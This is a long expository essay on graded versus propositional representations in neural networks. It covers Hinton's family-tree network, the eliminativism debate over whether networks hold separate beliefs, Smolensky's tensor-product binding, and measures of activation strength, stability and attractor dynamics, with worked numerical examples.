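# Graded and propositional representations in neural networks, and how to tell what a trained network knows

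## Two ideas of what it is to represent something

A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, as a database record stands for a customer or a pattern of firing in the brain stands for a face. Cognitive science uses such states to explain thought and behaviour, but its classical and connectionist traditions describe them differently. In the classical tradition, a piece of knowledge resembles a stored sentence, which the system either has or lacks. The connectionist tradition models the mind with networks of simple, neuron-like elements and treats a piece of knowledge as a network's readiness to produce a certain pattern of activity. That pattern may be strong, faint or blended with similar ones. Language models are networks of this sort, so anyone who asks whether a language model knows that whales are mammals has to decide what "knows" could mean for a system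 with no obvious store of sentences.

### Sentences in the head

The best-developed classical theory is the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived in a 1975 book. It holds that people think in a mental language with its own words and grammar. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Fodor's analysis of belief. A proposition is whatever fixes the conditions under which a statement is true. A person believes a proposition when their mind contains a mental sentence with that meaning and the sentence plays the role that beliefs play in reasoning and action. Philosophers call this role the "belief box". To believe that whales are mammals is to have the sentence *whales are mammals* in the box, and the analysis does not allow a sentence to be only partly in it.

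In this theory, mental sentences have parts, which help explain how people reason. A thinker can infer *Moby Dick is a mammal* from *whales are mammals* and *Moby Dick is a whale* by a mechanical operation on the form of the sentences, much as a computer manipulates strings. The parts also explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, since both thoughts use the same words in a different order. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this point to argue against connectionism. They granted that one can build a network with both capacities, but argued that one can just as well build a network with only one, so the connectionist framework does not explain why the two occur together in every mind we find.

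Classical theorists accept that a system can be said to believe something without storing a sentence that expresses it. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter without ever having considered the matter, and Fodor required an explicit sentence only where a belief takes part in a mental process. Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This usefully predicted the program's play, although the program contained no such sentence. Fodor's defenders reply that the program follows this rule without consulting it, and that only a rule the system consults needs a representation.

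### Units, weights and patterns

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, which in the models discussed here is a number between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit pushes another's activation up (if the weight is positive) or down (if it is negative). Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave the equations that many later models use. Unit j multiplies the activation y of each unit i that feeds it by the weight w on the connection between them, and adds up the results. The sum is its net input:

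xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ

The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, then turns the net input into the unit's own activation:

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

Suppose two units with activations of 0.9 and 0.4 feed a third through weights of 2 and −1. The net input is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, which gives the third unit an activation of about 0.80. A net input of zero would give 0.5, and −1.4 would give about 0.20. (Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each unit's net input, which makes the unit easier or harder to turn on.) Hinton (1986) pointed out in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that an activation of exactly 1 would take an infinite net input, so a unit of this kind is never completely on or off.

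The activation pattern is the set of values that a group of units takes while the network processes a particular input. The pattern changes from input to input, but the weights change only during learning. Back-propagation, the learning procedure in both 1986 papers, compares the network's output with the desired output and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

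A network therefore stores knowledge differently from a conventional computer, which keeps each item at an address and fetches it from there. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) write that patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere". The weights allow the network to re-create them, and because each weight helps to store many patterns, no single memory can be traced to one place. Hinton and his co-authors accepted that such a system has no sharp boundary between remembering something and plausibly reconstructing it, a consequence many people find odd.

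### Local and distributed representation

In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units stands for each thing, and each unit helps represent many things.

The choice affects what happens when a network learns. Suppose it learns that chimpanzees like onions. With one unit per animal, learning changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit, so the network needs an extra mechanism to make any guess about gorillas. If chimpanzees and gorillas instead have similar patterns over the same units, the changed weights alter the effects of both patterns, and the network becomes more likely to represent gorillas as liking onions too. Hinton and colleagues also observed that adding a new concept to a local scheme requires an all-or-none decision about when to assign it a unit, whereas small changes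 to the weights can split a distributed pattern into two variants.

They wrote that distributed representations are better seen as one way of implementing more abstract schemes, such as semantic networks, and did not offer their account as a refutation of the classical picture. They added that this implementation has useful properties of its own, such as automatic generalisation. Other connectionists go further and hold that networks replace symbol manipulation altogether.

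### Hinton's family trees

A small network from the same year shows both kinds of representation. Hinton drew two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The trees contain 104 facts of the form *Colin has-aunt Jennifer*, using twelve relationships such as father, aunt and nephew. The network had to produce the last term from the first two.

Its input was local, with one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships, so nothing in the input made Colin more like his sister Charlotte than like an Italian grandfather. The person units fed six hidden units (units that are neither input nor output), and the relationship units fed another six. Activation then passed through layers of twelve and six units to 24 output units, again one per person. Hinton trained the network with 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts. By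 the end, all the correct output units had activations above 0.8 and all the others were below 0.2.

The network had to form its own distributed code for people in six hidden units. Hinton used each unit's incoming weights to work out what it responded to. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. None of this information was explicit in the input. Because most of the units ignored nationality, each English person had almost the same pattern as the Italian in the corresponding position, so what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other.

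No unit in this group tracked sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The likely reason is that every relationship term in the set already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the first person adds nothing. One of the hidden units for relationships did predict the sex of the answer. The code reflects what the task required, and it can omit a fact as basic as whether Colin is male.

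Hinton tested the network on the four facts left out of training, in two runs from different random starting weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are weak evidence of how well such networks generalise, and the inspection of the hidden units is more informative. The test answers did differ from the trained ones in degree, with a narrower gap in activation between right and wrong output units. In the run that Hinton displayed, the network also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family every time.

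### Graded against all-or-none

In *Implicit learning and consciousness* (2001), the psychologists Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez tried to explain how people learn regularities that they cannot report. They thought that classical theories had too few options, because if knowledge consists of symbols that are either present or absent, unconscious knowledge can only be conscious knowledge without the consciousness. They proposed that representations are activation patterns that vary in quality, by which they meant strength, stability in time and distinctiveness. They contrasted the "all-or-none" propositional representations of classical theories with graded ones, each of which can convey "the extent to which what it refers to is indeed present".

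They also reserved the word "representation" for activation patterns rather than weights, because the system can never directly access the knowledge in its weights. That knowledge becomes apparent only when it shapes a pattern. They held that even a weak memory trace influences processing all the time, rather than being a static proposition stored until some process retrieves it.

Their phrase joins "all-or-none" to "propositional", and much of the literature groups "local" with them, but being graded, being distributed and being non-propositional are three separate properties. A representation is graded if it can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Whether it is distributed depends on how many units carry it and whether those units also carry other things. It is propositional if its content can be true or false, as *Jennifer is Colin's aunt* can be and *English* or *middle generation*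 alone cannot.

In the output layer of the family-tree network, a representation can be propositional in content, local in form and graded in strength, a combination that the package rules out. When the input is *Colin* and *has-aunt*, activity in Jennifer's output unit completes the true proposition that Jennifer is Colin's aunt. The code is local because Jennifer has a unit to herself, and graded because that unit's activity may reach 0.95 or only 0.55.

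Other combinations are also easy to find. Hinton and colleagues analysed a code for a dot's position in which each unit covers a large circular zone and is either on or off. The zones overlap, so the set of active units locates the dot more precisely than any single unit could. This code is distributed and its units are all-or-none, but it represents a place rather than a proposition. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* notes that some classical models represent concepts as sets of shared features, so that many concepts use the same resources. The philosopher Tim van Gelder defined distributed representation by this same property.

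Defenders of mental sentences can also allow for degrees. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe probabilistic languages of thought, which combine sentence-like structures with probabilistic inference. Researchers have used these to model how people acquire number concepts and intuitive theories. The models vary how probable a sentence is, which differs from how strongly a representation is present. For example, someone may hold a proposition vividly and steadily in mind while giving it a probability of 10 per cent.

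### What the contrast changes for an inspector

In a classical system, an inspector can search for a stored item and report whether it is there. A trained network has weights, which mix everything it has learned, and activation patterns, which exist only while it processes something. The inspector has to choose inputs, observe the patterns or the outputs, and decide what counts as knowing. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that a layered network can be said to "know" a family fact if it produces the third term when given the first two. Applying this criterion also requires a threshold. Hinton trained the network to a standard of 0.8 and 0.2 but used a cut-off of 0.5 to score the four test facts. A stricter cut-off could only have lowered the score, even though the network would have been the same.

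A yes-or-no verdict can also suggest events that never happened. Munakata and McClelland (2003), in *Connectionist models of development*, describe a network that learned the properties of various birds, fish, trees and flowers, including that a pine tree has no leaves (it has needles). Early in training, its activation for *has leaves*, given the pine, settled near 0.45, roughly the share of all objects in the training set that have leaves. The activation rose to about 0.65 once the network had separated plants from animals, since most of the plants had leaves, and fell as the network learned to distinguish the pine from the other plants. An inspector using a cut-off of 0.5 would report that the network acquired a false belief and later gave it up. But the weights changed in small steps throughout, and no stored item was added or removed when the activation crossed 0.5.

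The network whose hidden unit separates English from Italian people is sensitive to nationality, because it responds differently to the two groups. But Cleeremans (2008), in *Consciousness*, argues that it knows nothing about nationality and has no access to the fact that it represents nationality. Borrowing a phrase from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, Cleeremans says such representations are "in the system" but not "for the system". On this view, finding nationality in the hidden units shows what information the network carries, but leaves open whether it has any belief about where Colin comes from.

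To avoid questions about whether a network really understands what "old" means, Hinton suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active, so that each unit corresponds to a way of dividing the people into two sets. Hinton added that this is an idealisation, because units with intermediate activations have borderline cases. The description also applies only to single units, whereas the 104 facts all pass through the same weights. Philosophers have disputed whether a network that answers every question correctly using shared weights holds 104 separate beliefs or none.

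## Whether a network holds separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, gave the best-known argument that a network holds no separate beliefs. They argued that if networks with shared, distributed weights turn out to be the right model of human memory, then people have no beliefs either. Beliefs would turn out not to exist, like witches or phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Philosophers call this position eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that such networks are the right model. They expected opponents of connectionism to welcome the argument, since anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use it to reject the networks.

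### What people assume about beliefs

The first premise concerns folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. According to Ramsey and colleagues, people who do this assume that a belief has a meaning, that it can cause other beliefs and actions, and that it is "functionally discrete", so that it can appear, disappear or have effects while other beliefs stay the same. Ramsey and colleagues called these assumptions propositional modularity.

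In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. People ordinarily assume that one of these happened, even if nobody ever finds out which.

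Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thought the first half of this was too strict. Someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets having unplugged something, and in everyday talk these are two beliefs. Strictly, then, people gain and lose beliefs in small clusters. Egan accepted the premise with that qualification, which does not affect the rest of the argument.

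Many older models of memory store beliefs separately. In a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, each stored proposition has its own node. A modeller can delete the node for *cats have paws* without changing the others, and can check whether a particular search activated it.

### Two networks that differ by one fact

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that answers similar questions without any such nodes. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units coded the subject of a sentence (dogs, cats or fish) and the other eight coded the property ascribed to it, so *dogs have fur* became 11000011 00001111. They used back-propagation to train the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as *fish have legs*, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly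 accepted *cats have legs* and rejected *cats have scales*, two propositions that were not in the training set.

Network B had the same design and was trained on the same propositions plus one more, *fish have eggs*. In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. But the two networks' weights differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues found no part of Network B that they could identify as the added proposition. Every answer passes through the same four hidden units, so the weights that produce the answer about dogs' fur also help produce the answer about cats' gills. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a part in the network's answer to another. Folk psychology requires that question to have an answer, so by their argument nothing in the network can be a belief.

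The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights usually end up with different final weights, so a difference between the two networks need not come from the added proposition. Two of the 16 input units also happen to be off in all of the first sixteen propositions and on in *fish have eggs*, the seventeenth. Back-propagation changes a weight only when the unit that feeds it is active, so only the seventeenth proposition trained the eight weights leading from those two units. Setting those weights to zero would leave the other sixteen answers unchanged. It might or might not spoil the answer about eggs, because training on that proposition changed shared weights too. Network B is therefore a poor illustration of shared storage, but the general point still holds, because no weights would depend on one proposition alone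 in this way if the code were different or the new proposition were about paws.

Ramsey and colleagues limited the argument to models with three features. The weights must store information in a widely distributed way, single hidden units must be hard to interpret as symbols, and the modeller must offer the network as a rival to other psychological theories. Someone who regards a network as an implementation of a semantic network, as Hinton and his co-authors were willing to do, can accept the argument and still hold that beliefs exist. Hinton's family-tree network also fits the second condition poorly, since some of its hidden units track nationality and generation, although none of them stands for a whole fact.

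One could train any number of networks on slightly different lists that all include *dogs have fur*. Each would contain that information, but Ramsey and colleagues also argued that the networks would share no feature that a connectionist could describe, so systems that believe that dogs have fur would not form a class about which a science could discover laws. Clark rejected this standard in *Beyond Eliminativism*. Good higher-level explanations often group together physically different mechanisms, and Clark thought that talk of beliefs may do the same even if it picks out no discrete inner states.

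Even if folk psychology is wrong about beliefs, beliefs may still exist, just as the planets exist although Ptolemy was wrong about them. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that it is a judgement call whether belief is more like a planet or more like phlogiston, which does not exist. Stich, one of those colleagues, later argued in *Do True Believers Exist?* that no correct theory of reference settles such cases, so the claim that beliefs do not exist is probably neither true nor false. Someone inspecting a network can still investigate the narrower question of whether what it has learned about one matter can act, or be lost, separately from the rest.

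### Where separate states might be

Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins were among those who suggested looking for beliefs in the hidden units' activation patterns, since each proposition produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues gave the pattern for *dogs have fur* in Network A as the four numbers 21, 75, 73 and 12. They objected that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs. Most people have believed for years, even while asleep, that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a network has one pattern at a time and loses it when the input changes. Another difficulty is that Network A also has a distinctive hidden pattern for *fish have legs*, which it rejects. Separate patterns show that the network can distinguish two propositions, which it can do without accepting either.

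Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that a network's beliefs are closer to dispositions. A sugar cube is soluble even when dry, and a network may likewise believe that dogs have fur because it would respond correctly if someone presented the proposition. On this view, beliefs last while they are not in use, as they should. It also implies that Network A believes cats have legs, which nobody taught it. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such dispositions cannot act separately. Clouseau may reach his conclusion from his belief about the train without using his belief about the hotel, but they saw no way to say that a network's disposition to answer one question helped, or failed to help, produce its answer to another.

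How damaging this is depends on what classical theories can offer instead. Classical theorists also treat a belief with no stored sentence, such as the one about elephants on Jupiter, as a disposition, and Egan pointed out that they have not explained how such a belief plays a role in reasoning. Classical theories share the problem only in part, because a classical mind still has some explicitly stored sentences, and those can act one at a time.

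Egan's main objection is to an inference made by Ramsey and colleagues. They argued that because no identifiable part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of that proposition causes nothing in particular. This follows only if a cause must be a separate part. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia is a counterexample, because it has a distinct role in producing the disease even though the complex chemical structure that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemists' theories.

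Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, challenged the same step with a working model. They read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that whenever the shared units and connections are active, everything they encode is active too. Egan describes Forster and Saidel's counterexample as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

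Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Let two input units feed one output unit whose activation is just the weighted sum of its inputs, and allow negative activations. The network should respond with 2 to the input pattern (1, 1) and with 1 to the pattern (1, −1). Weights of (1, 1) store the first fact, and weights of (0.5, −0.5) store the second. Adding them gives the network its actual weights:

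(1, 1) + (0.5, −0.5) = (1.5, 0.5)

The first pattern now produces 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the second produces 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Both weights help to store both facts. If we subtract what the second fact contributed, both weights change and the response to the second pattern falls to 0, but the response to the first stays at 2. The second fact also has no effect when the network answers the first question, since its contribution is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

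The cancellation is exact because the two input patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them unit by unit and adding the products gives zero. The codes for dogs and cats in Network A overlap heavily, so what the network learns about one will usually affect its answers about the other. Beliefs can therefore be more or less separate. A defender of the original argument can still reply that a fact that can be removed so cleanly was never truly distributed, because it has its own direction in the space of possible weights. The two sides then disagree mainly about the word "distributed". They can agree that nobody would find the two facts by examining the weights 1.5 and 0.5 one at a time, and that a suitable intervention would separate them.

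Clark proposed to identify the belief that caused an action by asking what would have happened without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. Stich objected that the test fails when another belief could have led to the same result, which makes Clouseau the harder case. If Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train, then without it he might have thought of the hotel and reached the same conclusion, and the test would wrongly imply that the train belief played no part. Similarly, if an experimenter removes one piece of learning from a network and its answer does not change, that piece may still have contributed to the original answer. In the two-weight example, we could settle the matter by calculating how much each fact contributed to the sum on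 that occasion. But hidden units with S-shaped response curves do not simply add contributions up, so there may be no single correct way to determine each fact's share.

The difficulty does not arise on the view Stich attributes to Dennett, which holds that anything that behaves appropriately has beliefs, whatever its mechanism. On that view, no discovery about a network's weights could count against its having beliefs, or reveal a belief that didn't also show up in its behaviour. Clark set a stricter standard, requiring a true believer to grasp the concepts involved and have a conscious mental life. Network A does not meet that standard, however its weights are arranged.

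### Whether thoughts need parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that separate states are not enough, because the states must also have parts. Their example is the inference from *A and B* to *A*. A network might make it with a node labelled "A&B" that excites another labelled "A". A classical machine uses a rule that writes *P* whenever an expression of the form *P&Q* appears on its tape. The rule works for any sentences because the expression for *A* is literally part of the expression for *A and B*. The network's labels are only for the reader, and changing them all would not change how the network behaves.

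In their view, spreading each node over many units does not help, because the physical parts this gives a representation need not mean anything. Building concepts out of features is not enough either. *Has a handle* may be one of the features that define a cup, but it is not part of the concept in the way that the word "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they called this link "systematicity". Without it, a mind would be like a tourist with a phrase book, who could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They also argued that people can in principle understand indefinitely many sentences. A classical machine that runs out of memory can be given more tape and otherwise stay the same, but adding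 units to a network changes the machine itself.

Their most concrete objection concerns keeping track of who did what. Suppose a network represents *John loves Mary* by switching on the features *John-agent*, *loves* and *Mary-patient*. To represent *John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally*, it switches on three more. The same six features also fit *John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary*. The modeller can remove the ambiguity by using more specific features, such as *agent of a loving of Mary*, but would then need roughly as many basic features as the language has sentences.

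### Structure without separate symbols

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, presented work that began as a response to this attack. The method separates the roles in a structure from whatever fills them. Each filler has an activation pattern f, and each role has a pattern r. To bind them, the network multiplies every element of one by every element of the other and gives each product a unit of its own. This is the tensor product, f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

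s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

For a small example, let John be (3, 1) and Mary (1, 2), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). The example leaves out the verb because it is the same throughout. Each filler has two values and each role has two, so their product takes four units.

| Unit | John as lover | Mary as loved | Sum: John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
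| first filler value × first role value | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| first filler value × second role value | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| second filler value × first role value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| second filler value × second role value | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

All four units help represent both people, and the two sentences have different patterns. We can find the lover in (4, 2, 3, −1) by multiplying each pair of units by the lover pattern, adding, and dividing by 2 (the sum of the squares of the pattern's elements). The first pair gives (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 and the second gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, so the lover is (3, 1), which is John. Using the pattern for the loved one instead gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so the loved one is (1, 2), which is Mary.

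Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, reports that such recovery is exact if each role has only one filler and the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Two role units allow at most two such patterns. If a modeller adds a third role without a third unit, the recovered fillers begin to blend. This scheme therefore degrades gradually, whereas a row of dedicated slots works perfectly until it is full and then takes nothing more. To solve the problem about Bill and Sally, the pattern for a whole clause can itself serve as a filler, bound to a role such as *first clause*, which keeps Mary attached to John's loving. Each level of this nesting multiplies the number of units.

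Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, describes Smolensky's vectors as encodings of classical trees and maintains that Smolensky's solution still does not work. In a mental sentence, the symbol for Mary is physically present, so it can have effects. The pattern (4, 2, 3, −1) contains neither (3, 1) nor (1, 2), and a critic can say that these parts exist only for a mathematician who knows how to extract them.

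A circuit described by Smolensky answers part of this objection because it does the extraction itself. When a role's pattern is put on one set of units, the filler's pattern appears on another. In a network with such a circuit, John's place in the structure affects what happens next. The philosopher David Chalmers reported experiments in which distributed representations supported operations that depended on their structure, and he offered these as a counterexample to the view that parts must be explicitly present to have effects.

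Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of why every mind is systematic is harder to meet. A designer who chooses the roles in advance shows only that a network can be systematic. In simulations from the 1990s, Phillips and Halford found that two widely used kinds of network generalised less well over structure than human subjects did, and that networks built on tensor products overcame this limitation. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity. Current language models handle *John loves the girl* and *the girl loves John* equally well, although nobody programmed the roles of lover and loved into them. Learning can therefore produce systematic behaviour, but the behaviour alone does not show whether anything like roles and fillers is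 responsible.

It is also unclear whether Smolensky refuted the classical view or adopted a version of it. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, notes that Smolensky and others meant their models to be non-classical, but also claimed that the models had a combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn used those two features to distinguish classical theories from connectionist ones. Smolensky wanted networks to process these structures by satisfying many soft constraints at once, and expected a network that merely imitated a rule-following machine to be as brittle as one.

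### Faint representations and firm doubts

The tensor product also shows that a representation can be graded and have the structure of a proposition. Reducing every unit in *John loves Mary* to 30 per cent of its activation gives the pattern (1.2, 0.6, 0.9, −0.3). The lover is now (0.9, 0.3) and the loved one (0.3, 0.6), which are weaker versions of John and Mary in the same roles. The proposition is the same, although random noise would corrupt this pattern more easily than the original.

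Representing a proposition more weakly is different from assigning it a lower probability. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. Credences obey rules that the strengths of representations do not. A credence of 0.1 in rain requires a credence of 0.9 in no rain, but a system may represent both possibilities weakly or both strongly.

Suppose two forecasting systems each have two units that together represent *rain tomorrow* and a third that gives its probability. In the first system, the activations are 1, 1 and 0.1, a clear representation that rain is unlikely. In the second, they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, a faint representation that rain is likely. If an inspector reduces each system to a single score by multiplying the average of the first two activations by the third, the scores are 0.10 and 0.09. An inspector who saw only these scores would probably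 report that both systems represent rain as unlikely.

Two further tests would distinguish the systems. The first is a reminder that carries no evidence, such as the bare phrase "rain tomorrow". It might bring the first two units to full activation in both systems, but the first system would still score 0.1, while the second would rise to 0.9. The second test is evidence, such as a barometer reading that is nine times as likely if rain is coming as if it is not. By the rules of probability, this reading should raise the first system's odds on rain from 1 to 9 to even, a credence of 0.5, though the activation of its first two units need not change. Anyone who wants to attribute credences to an AI system, as Chalmers has since proposed, has to distinguish changes in credence from changes in activation.

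Some networks have no separate unit for probability, so one activation has to represent both a proposition and its probability. The pine tree's early activation for *has leaves* behaved much like a credence, because it reflected how common leaves were in training. In Network A, an output of 0.05 is a confident "false", and 0.5 is the least committed answer. In a network where units rest at zero until something excites them, 0.05 might mean only that the proposition's unit has barely been excited.

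## How strength, stability and distinctiveness are defined and measured

Cleeremans and Jiménez define three ways in which an activation pattern can be more or less present. Its strength is how many units take part in it and how strongly activated they are. Its stability is how long the system can keep it active during processing. Its distinctiveness is how little it overlaps with the patterns for similar things. (The 2001 text says that distinctiveness "refers to the extent of overlap", which has it backwards. Cleeremans later changed the wording to an inverse relation.)

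These definitions are verbal, so anyone comparing two patterns also has to choose how to calculate each property, and reasonable choices can give conflicting results.

### Strength and direction

The most direct measures of strength are the number of active units and the sum of their activations. A common measure of distinctiveness is one minus the cosine similarity of two patterns. The cosine similarity is the sum of the unit-by-unit products of the two patterns, divided by the product of their lengths. A pattern's length is the square root of the sum of its squared activations.

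cos(A, B) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² × √Σᵢ bᵢ²)

If no activation is negative, the cosine ranges from 0, for patterns with no active units in common, to 1, for patterns whose activations are in the same proportions. The table shows these measures for four patterns over six units.

| Pattern | Active units | Summed activation | Length | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 2.7 | 1.56 | 1 |
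| Weak A = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 1 |
| B = (0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0) | 3 | 2.7 | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| C = (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45) | 6 | 2.7 | 1.10 | 0.71 |

Weak A has a third of A's activation in every unit, so the two differ in strength but not in direction, like the full and faint versions of *John loves Mary*. B is as strong as A but has a different direction. A and B share two of their three active units, so their cosine is 1.62 / 2.43 = 0.67 and their distinctiveness is 0.33.

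Strength combines the number of active units with how active each one is. C has twice as many active units as A, each half as active. C is stronger by number of active units, A is stronger by vector length, and the two are equal by summed activation. In practice, the measure that matters depends on the part of the network that receives the pattern. A unit with equal weights from all six units would get the same net input from A and C, but a unit that responded only to activations above 0.5 would not respond to C. Counting active units also requires a cut-off, because logistic units are never completely off.

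Cleeremans and Jiménez also write of a trace's "relative strength in the relevant information-processing pathways", which sounds more like a property of weights than of activations. A unit's activation alone does not show whether the pathway or the input is strong, because an input of 0.5 through a weight of 2 has the same effect as an input of 1 through a weight of 1.

### How long a pattern lasts

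The simplest measure of stability is a pattern's half-life, the time its activation takes to halve after its input ends. If every activation shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step, the half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 steps. If every activation halves at each step, the half-life is one step. A and weak A have the same half-life if they decay at the same rate, so this measure is independent of strength.

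Many networks do not decay in this way, because their units excite one another and keep a pattern going. An attractor is a state that a network moves towards and then stays in. The best-known network with attractors is the one John Hopfield described in 1982. As *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* explains, each of its N neurons is either firing (+1) or silent (−1). The strength of the connection between two neurons is the product of their values in each stored pattern, summed over all the patterns and divided by N. Two neurons therefore excite each other if their values usually match across the patterns, and inhibit each other if they usually differ. At each step, a randomly chosen neuron adds up the weighted activity of the others and takes the sign of the total as its new value.

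Suppose a network of six neurons stores only the pattern (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) and starts with the first neuron wrong. When that neuron's turn comes, the other five all push it towards +1, with a total of 5/6, and it switches. Hopfield showed that these updates never raise a quantity called the energy:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ xᵢJᵢⱼxⱼ

Here x is a neuron's state and J is the strength of a connection. In the example, the energy falls from −0.83 to −2.5 (not counting connections from a neuron to itself). Switching any single neuron would now raise the energy, so the network stays in this state.

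The network also recovers if it starts with two wrong neurons. With three, the result depends on which neuron updates first, and with four, the network settles into the mirror image of the stored pattern. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states from which the network reliably reaches it. An undisturbed attractor has no half-life, so a better measure of its stability is the largest disturbance from which the network still returns to it. Hopfield's scheme works for random patterns as long as there are far fewer patterns than neurons.

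An attractor can be a single point, but *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (2025) also lists lines and rings of stable states. A ring could hold any compass direction, for instance, so a representation can be stable and still vary continuously.

### Settling on an interpretation

Mathis and Mozer, in *Conscious and Unconscious Perception*, used attractors to model how people perceive words and shapes. Each specialised module in their model quickly maps its input to a rough output, then more slowly moves this output towards a meaningful state, such as the meaning of a known word. Each meaningful state is an attractor with its own unit, which becomes more active as the output approaches the attractor and pulls the output closer. Another attractor, the rest state, represents the absence of meaningful input.

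Mathis and Mozer measured stability by how slowly the output changes. If the output moves a distance d in one step, that step scores e^(−d), which is 1 if the output doesn't move and about 0.37 if it moves a distance of 1. They averaged these scores, giving recent steps more weight, and counted the output as stable once the average passed a threshold. They proposed that stable states other than rest are the contents of consciousness. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie hold a similar view.

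This measure and the half-life can give different results. If A and weak A both lose a tenth of their activation in a step, A moves 0.16 and scores 0.86, while weak A moves 0.05 and scores 0.95. Weak A counts as more stable, although both decay at the same rate. A network with no activation would get a perfect score, so the rest state needs an exception.

One of their simulations concerns an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Marcel, who showed people a context word, an ambiguous word and a target, and asked whether the target was a real word. When people saw the ambiguous word clearly, it sped up their responses only to targets related to the meaning that fitted the context. They took 499 milliseconds for these, 547 for targets related to the other meaning and 541 for unrelated targets. When Marcel showed the ambiguous word too briefly for them to notice it, it sped up their responses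 to targets related to either meaning. They took 511 milliseconds for targets related to the meaning that fitted the context, 520 for those related to the other meaning and 548 for unrelated targets.

The model reproduced the pattern of results with twenty word meanings represented over 50 units. Given enough time, it settled on the meaning that fitted the context, and the basin of that meaning's attractor grew. When the input lasted only five cycles, the output always fell back to rest, but on the way it partly activated both meanings and widened both basins a little, so the unstable pattern left a latent trace. Patterns can also overlap heavily and still be separate attractors. In this simulation, related meanings matched on 48 of the 50 units, a cosine of 0.92.

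Another simulation separates stability from strength. If a central square flashes briefly and two flanking squares follow about 75 milliseconds later, people report only the flankers, yet they respond to the display as quickly as when they see the central square. In the model, a second module responds to the total activity it receives, whether or not the first module has settled. Its response took between 51 and 54 cycles at every interval between the central square and the flankers, although the first module never settled on the central square at the intermediate interval. Mathis and Mozer built the suppression of that square into the model, so the simulation does not explain why the flankers hide it. They predicted that the effect would weaken or vanish if people had to tell a square from a circle, because fine distinctions need a settled state.

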